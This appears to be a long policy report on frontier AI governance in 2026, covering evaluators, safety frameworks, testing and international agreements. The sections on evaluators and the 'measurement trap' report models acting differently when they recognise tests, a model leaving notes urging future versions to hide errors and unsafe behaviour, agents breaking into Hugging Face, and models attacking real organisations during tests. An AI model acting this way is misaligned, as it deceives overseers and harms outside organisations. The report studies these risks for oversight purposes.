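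The government could block a model it judged unsafe. Developers would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law. A blocked release would hurt a company far more than California's fines. Thezvi worries most that the rest of the plan lacks such strong enforcement, so a company might pass weak tests or submit an empty report without consequence.

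Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports criticism from people who think the plan is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. His own plan carries some of that risk, because by his estimate American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits in a year could use up six months of that lead if a company's research depended entirely on its newest model. The company would lose less time if older models could do most of the same work.

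### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks such plans are bids for regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He said this about Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported in December that he had said the same about the new plan.

Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints Sacks's September argument that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He added that they already have commercial reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits. In August he had compared pre-release testing to queuing at the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences. Freedom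 Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that the delays would hand victory to China.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with heavy rules. It also questions the independence of METR, a leading evaluator, because its funders have personal and financial ties to Anthropic.

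The argument about newcomers is weaker than it looks, at least against the June framework, because a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt. The rules would apply to it only as it grew, though investors might take that into account from the start. Amodei's position on liability also weakens the claim of regulatory capture. A company seeking rules for its own benefit would probably ask Congress for protection from lawsuits and state laws, and he opposes both protections. The objection about evaluators is stronger. If a few firms with close ties to one developer decide what counts as safe, that developer could gain an advantage even under a well-written law.

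Sacks is partly right that companies can slow down alone. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused new frontier releases. Google, however, had launched four new frontier models since mid-October, another example of the developers' dilemma. Amodei argues for legislation because it would also bind developers who refuse to cooperate. Lawsuits can't fully replace legislation, because they come after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer is able to pay.

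Another objection concerns the officials who would hold these powers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had talked at length about controlling AI but had said nothing about controlling the people who could switch it off. Sacks fears that a Democratic government would use model approvals to censor political opinions. But in June he defended an order that switched off two models on the basis of a private letter, and the Commerce Department can still issue such orders. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The bill being negotiated in the Senate would at least let a company challenge such a decision in court.

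## Company safety frameworks and the evaluators who test models

Since American law sets few limits on frontier AI, developers have written most of the detailed safety rules themselves. These rules are set out in frontier safety frameworks, where a company describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions it will take if a model acquires them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, counts these frameworks among the foundations of the EU's AI Act and the state laws in California and New York. Outside evaluators do some of the testing, usually on terms they have negotiated with the developer.

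### From a threshold to a decision

A framework starts with a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

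Testers then try to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, often by giving it simulated targets. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how Newton Cheng of Anthropic launched a thousand copies of a model in 2024, each instructed to hack into a computer or website and steal data. If a model crosses the threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the weights.

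Tests often don't settle whether a model has reached a risk threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level, though it had rated earlier models one level lower, at High. A framework therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Doubt leads to stronger safeguards if the company must show that a model is below the threshold, but to an ordinary release if somebody must first prove that it is above.

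The company usually makes that judgement itself, after choosing the threshold and running or commissioning the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints, a company in a race can easily persuade itself to cut its precautions short.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had such a constraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, paired levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model is about to reach the next level before the protections for it are ready. The policy also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and committed the company to updating the document regularly.

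Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and gave several reasons. Semafor reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that regulation was lacking. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's main argument, that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

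This argument is the developers' dilemma again. It is weaker if the rivals are in an assurance game, because a public promise to pause then gives them a reason to be careful too, and withdrawing the promise removes that reason. Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever named rivals did the same. That would have answered its objection to pausing alone, but, like a treaty, it would have required a way to check on the rivals.

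Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old trigger with a safety roadmap, recommendations for the whole industry, and risk reports with a procedure for external review. The company had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

External review has already had some effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's February argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. A reviewer can get a company to correct its reasoning in public, but no one has to stop training as a result.

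Critics quickly called the change a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped commitment. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

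The commitment mattered only when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it for that reason, though it can fairly reply that it always reserved the right to update the policy. Its decision this autumn to postpone a training run shows that it can still slow down when it wants to, but its rivals and the public cannot count on it to do so.

### The government institutes

Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that examined Fable's safeguards. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Developers work with both institutes under voluntary agreements.

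US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Each ran its own tests, which together covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. Their full technical report came out four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so the public could not use it to object before the release.

The institutes have been good at getting particular flaws fixed. In 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts for its users online. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers first thought attackers could not use them, but then combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI sent OpenAI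 more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse, and some fixes involved retraining a model.

Safeguards have also improved more generally. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British science ministry (DSIT), reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

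Repairs like this benefit the developer as well as the public, which is probably why they happen so fast. Neither institute can itself make a company delay a release, and DSIT says AISI's trends report isn't meant to recommend policy. But CAISI is part of the department that switched off Fable and Mythos, so developers have more reason to take its findings seriously than AISI's.

Both institutes also belong to an international network of similar bodies, which began in November 2024 with ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The members compare methods and run joint tests, which can make their results easier to compare. The network cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

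### Evaluators inside the companies

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside testers tend to get limited access to the model, limited information about it and limited time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Embedded evaluators are an attempt to reduce these limits. They work inside the company, where they can follow a model through its training and talk to the people building it.

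METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot during those two months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. On 15 October Anthropic went further, announcing that six METR staff now had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still have no access to customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

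The right to publish was harder to agree on. According to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic gave up much of that control for METR. It cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

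Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate job:

- **Apollo** will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed such behaviour, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
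- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

| | Access | Independence | Right to publish | Power to act on a finding |
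|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI** | Voluntary; has included unreleased models and versions with safeguards removed | Government body | Publishes its own reports | Informs and advises; cannot block a model |
| **CAISI** | Voluntary; has included early access to products | Government body | Has published full evaluations | None of its own; its department can restrict exports |
| **METR at Anthropic** | Close to that of the company's risk assessors | Takes no money from AI companies | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute | Publicity |
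| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Four months; agreed claims, models and staff | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Publicity |
| **METR at OpenAI** | One training run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed scope | Publishes, subject to redactions and delays | Publicity |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Unpaid; OpenAI approves the team | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | Can go to the board's safety committee |
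| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Training runs and model internals | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Will publish what it learns | Researchers can use its findings to make fixes |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that OpenAI's version falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. These rules would give an employee good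 reason not to report that managers had skipped a test.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That is a serious omission, because a company that writes its own rules needs someone else to check that it follows them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists this check among the things embedded evaluators can do. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce will at least publish which access requests OpenAI refused, so readers can see how the pilot went.

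Even with more access, evaluators would have too few people to use it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit got six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

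Funding is another difficulty, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees risks losing them if it is too harsh. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. METR avoids this problem by relying on donations and public grants, including some from AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The American Conservative, however, objected to its donors' ties to Anthropic. However an evaluator is funded, it works at a company only because the company invited it.

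Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. The auditors under the White House accord have the same weakness, so somebody else has to act, as California did in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI, citing Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Evaluators' reports could become evidence in cases like this, which may make companies more careful but also more anxious about what evaluators see.

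### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from a security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike in AISI's earlier simulations, the designers planted no route for the attacker to find. Testers told each model to take control of the research part of the network and gave it no hints.

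| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which does not prove that it would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing as well (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). But the sample is large enough to rule out a fluke. The more important limit is that the model attacked the same network in all 12 runs, so the results are little guide to how often it would succeed against others.

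Several features made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off safeguards that the public versions of the models keep. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and a setup error initially gave the models more access than AISI had intended. The network lacked the cloud services that most organisations use, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed, and bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

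Another evaluator, Irregular, had reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, because "hardened" can mean different things and Irregular's targets may have had defences that Zero Energy lacked. But OpenAI's definition of Critical also depends on the word "hardened", so a company that had seen only Irregular's report would have had a better case for rating the model lower. AISI's result supports the Critical rating that OpenAI gave both Astra models.

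The NCSC then told British organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old systems they cannot monitor. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought the newest models might be able to break into some British company networks on their own. He cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI plans to correct the setup error and test models from both outside and inside the network.

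None of this placed a duty on OpenAI. The EU's AI Office could order a provider to reduce a risk, but AISI cannot. Restricting one company's models also wouldn't help for long if Haigh is right that open-weight models will have comparable abilities during 2027, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The advice to potential victims may therefore have been the most useful response available, though it leaves them with the cost of defence.

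### The measurement trap

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A test becomes less useful once models can solve it. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that building harder tests will not solve this problem, and that AI tests are part of the industry they are supposed to judge.

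Their argument starts from an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Once people know how others will assess them, they work towards the measure and neglect what it was meant to represent. Schools teach to the test, for instance. AI developers compete on published benchmarks, so the benchmarks influence what they build. A model can then get better at passing safety tests without getting safer.

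Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Gasser and colleagues argue that an AI model could learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it. However, they overstate the speed when they describe models as adapting during a test, because a model's weights normally stay fixed then. The adaptation comes later, when developers train on similar problems or keep the versions that scored well.

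There is good evidence that benchmarks lose their value. OpenAI found that parts of several standard benchmarks were in GPT-4's training data. More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Familiarity with the old problems could explain the gap, but the new ones may also be harder.

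Models that recognise a test are a bigger worry, because they may behave well only while they think somebody is checking. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may act differently when they know they are being tested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Models can also be dangerous when they mistake real systems for simulated ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the Claude models that attacked real organisations during tests had believed they were in a simulation.

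How much it matters that a model may know it is being tested depends on what the test is for. A model cannot fake an ability it lacks, so when GPT-6.2 Astra took control of Zero Energy, it demonstrated the ability whether or not it knew it was in a test. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have lacked the skill, lacked the right tools or held back. Tests of honesty or obedience are the least reliable, because a model that only pretends to be well behaved produces the same result as one that is. Under a safety framework, a company relies on these weaker kinds of evidence whenever it concludes that a model is below a threshold or can be trusted.

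One remedy is to examine what models do outside tests. Independent researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. Apollo's project at OpenAI includes searching for misbehaviour during internal use, when models are doing real work. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is still much less developed than testing before it. Monitoring also has a milder form of the same weakness, since a model could learn to recognise the monitor.

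Gasser and colleagues also want several evaluators with different incentives to check one another. They compare AI testing to the Hubble telescope, whose main mirror had the wrong shape because the instrument used to check it was faulty and nobody made an effective independent check. Under their proposal, every major test would expire unless somebody showed that it still measured what it was meant to, and some organizations would mainly evaluate the evaluations. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is a small step in that direction, but six weeks with a team that OpenAI has approved is much less independent than what they propose.

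The proposal to rely less on fixed targets and more on review is riskier. Anthropic's old policy had a fixed trigger, and critics objected when the company replaced it with something more flexible. A company racing its competitors can use a flexible process to reach the answer it wants, as Hobbhahn warned. It would be safer to let the tests change but keep the threshold and the promised response fixed. Testers could then replace an outdated benchmark every few months without giving the company a new chance to decide whether it still wants to stop.

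## United Nations bodies, rival organisations and declarations between states

An evaluator can examine a model only if its developer agrees or a government can require it, and few governments can require it of a company based abroad. States have therefore tried to deal with AI together. By December 2026 they had a scientific panel, an annual conference, a human rights treaty and several rival organisations. These mostly produce shared knowledge and norms, though the treaty also creates legal duties for how states handle AI, without penalties for breaking them.

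### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity rather than as government delegates. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's main task is to write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can report that a safeguard fails but cannot tell governments to require a better one.

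The resolution doesn't give governments a vote on the report's wording, whereas they approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries line by line. That process takes longer but makes it harder for governments to disown the findings afterwards.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the 40 members of the UN's AI panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to AP (2026). The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 (UN, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies, but its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Two of the members are American, so the panel includes scientists from the leading AI country even though the US government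 opposes it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July, less than five months after its members' terms began. The *Preliminary Report* warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also says that policymakers need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel also found that more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines already exist, but that people rarely test whether they work. In September the panel published a brief on the loss of human control, a format that lets it respond to events without waiting a year.

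The panel synthesises existing research. The resolution gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's records, and no new money beyond voluntary contributions. When Guterres welcomed the September brief, he could only encourage AI companies to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel is also not allowed to cover military AI.

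The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel during a review in its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. This is close to the reauthorisation MacAskill wants for new institutions, but under the resolution the panel doesn't automatically lapse without a vote.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report predates the UN panel and covers some of the same subjects. Klein and Patrick recount that 28 countries agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science at a summit hosted by Britain in November 2023. The resulting report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. The UN panel also covers farming, jobs, culture and child safety, and it has to consider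 opportunities as well as risks.

Like the UN panel, the report summarises evidence and leaves policy to governments. Its narrower scope allows more technical detail. The panel has the better claim to represent the world, because the General Assembly appointed it and its members come from every UN region.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. That should help the two groups avoid accidental contradictions, but it makes them less useful as checks on each other. If both reach the same conclusion from the same studies, a government has little more reason to believe it than if only one had reached it.

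In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) argues that such efforts have mostly developed separately and should be connected. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and campaigners together. She compares AI policy today to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a definition of a car. A scientific report can help governments see which tests they need, but someone still has to write the tests and get countries to use the same ones.

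### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts up to two days a year. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts the figure at more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries. Giving each of 163 delegations three minutes to speak would take more than eight hours, so there was little time for bargaining.

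Governments didn't negotiate a joint text. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary listing four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first two are that AI holds promise for development and that countries differ greatly in computing power, data and skills. Few governments would dispute either point, and agreeing with them creates no obligations.

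The participants wanted different things from the meeting. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is a sensible priority for a government with no engineers who can examine the foreign models its citizens use. According to the EJIL article, access to AI is the theme most likely to produce real commitments.

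The statements showed much less agreement on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked them, but Japan, Türkiye and the main bloc of developing countries did not mention them. The statements also contained very little on where states should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must then consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. This is harder than writing a summary, because governments can refuse to agree.

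### Appeals and votes in New York

Some leaders want a more powerful body. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an appeal to UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) names 18 countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed it, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore but not the United States or China.

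Two days later, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the council that their industry could threaten humanity. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

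The American representative, Michael Kratsios, replied that such worries did not justify constraining AI with a "new global governance structure", according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. Both countries can veto Security Council resolutions, so the council cannot impose AI rules that either opposes.

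In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft supporting the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Russian reports give 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. CNews, a Russian technology news site, reports that Western countries disliked the draft's passages on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI.

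The EU had welcomed the panel, so it apparently objected to the draft because of its text or its sponsors. The narrow vote therefore doesn't mean that support for the panel had collapsed since February. But scientific advice is less useful if governments come to associate it with one group of countries. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

### The Council of Europe's convention

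The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It was the first treaty to set legally binding duties concerning AI, and countries outside Europe can join. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

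A state must ratify a treaty, not just sign it, before it is obliged to carry it out. This convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The United States signed under President Biden, but its present government is unlikely to ratify because it is hostile to international control of AI.

A state that joins must make sure that AI use respects human rights and does not undermine courts or elections. It must assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to challenge its decisions. For example, if a welfare office uses software to stop someone's payments, that person needs a way to find out and complain.

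These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", but must declare its choice. Two countries could therefore treat the same chatbot company very differently and both comply.

The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition matters because models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in July 2026. If a model attacked a hospital's network during a test, a state would struggle to argue that the research was harmless, so the convention may cover such a test more clearly than the EU's AI Act does.

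The states mainly monitor themselves. Each must set up or designate an independent oversight body, and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. The parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means, and no court can fine a state under the AI convention. People in Council of Europe countries can still take a case to the European Court of Human Rights, but under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

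The treaty contributes most to the aim of keeping many futures open, because it protects the courts and elections through which people can change course. But its widest exemptions are for the army and the security services, where AI could do most to help someone seize power.

### Three groups in five months

Between July and November 2026, three groups of states signed documents on AI. The first was China's group, in which 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which will have its headquarters there. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the organisation will promote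 cooperation and make sure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". China presents it as a way to narrow the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. None of these aims obliges a member to test a model or report an accident.

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains, started in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. VOA (2026) reports that ten countries have signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, which the State Department announced on 15 November. The signatories promise to work together against economic coercion and to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also want to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks on which the industry depends. These commitments don't require anyone to make a model safer, but preventing theft can help because a thief could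 remove the safeguards from a stolen model.

The third document, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), is mainly about safety. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, agreeing to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down any model under their control, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms would cover a model that misbehaves before release, but not copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

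The declaration is weaker on incidents. Its signatories "recognize the value" of classifying them the same way and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration has no deadlines, secretariat or penalties. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House accord in September but did not sign this declaration. Neither did the American government or any Chinese developer.

| | World AI Cooperation Organisation | Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration | Paris Declaration |
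|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 29 states, including China, Russia and Brazil | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone; also Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| **Setting rules** | Broad aims | Shared norms on supply chains and theft | Shared norms on testing, shutdown and accountability |
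| **Measurement** | No announced system | No announced system | Promise of common methods and published results |
| **Implementation** | A permanent organisation in Shanghai | Left to each member | Left to each signatory |
| **Enforcement** | None announced | Members' own laws against theft and smuggling | None |

Pax Silica could put the most pressure on others, because its members could restrict access to chips and other goods that AI developers need. So far they have promised to use that power to protect their own industries. If there were a safety agreement, they could also use that power against a country that broke it.

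### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the world's two leading AI powers, set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both points from a White House fact sheet, which uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the Chinese government's published account also mentioned the channel.

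Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that a country with a long lead doesn't open up its work to others. A channel for accidents is compatible with that position, since it doesn't require either side to give up anything it is developing.

In mid-November the channel was not yet working, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. The two sides still communicated mostly through senior officials contacting each other directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would use their next meeting to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share testing methods.

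That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump still opposed global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

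Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the talks refers more generally to keeping AI under human control.

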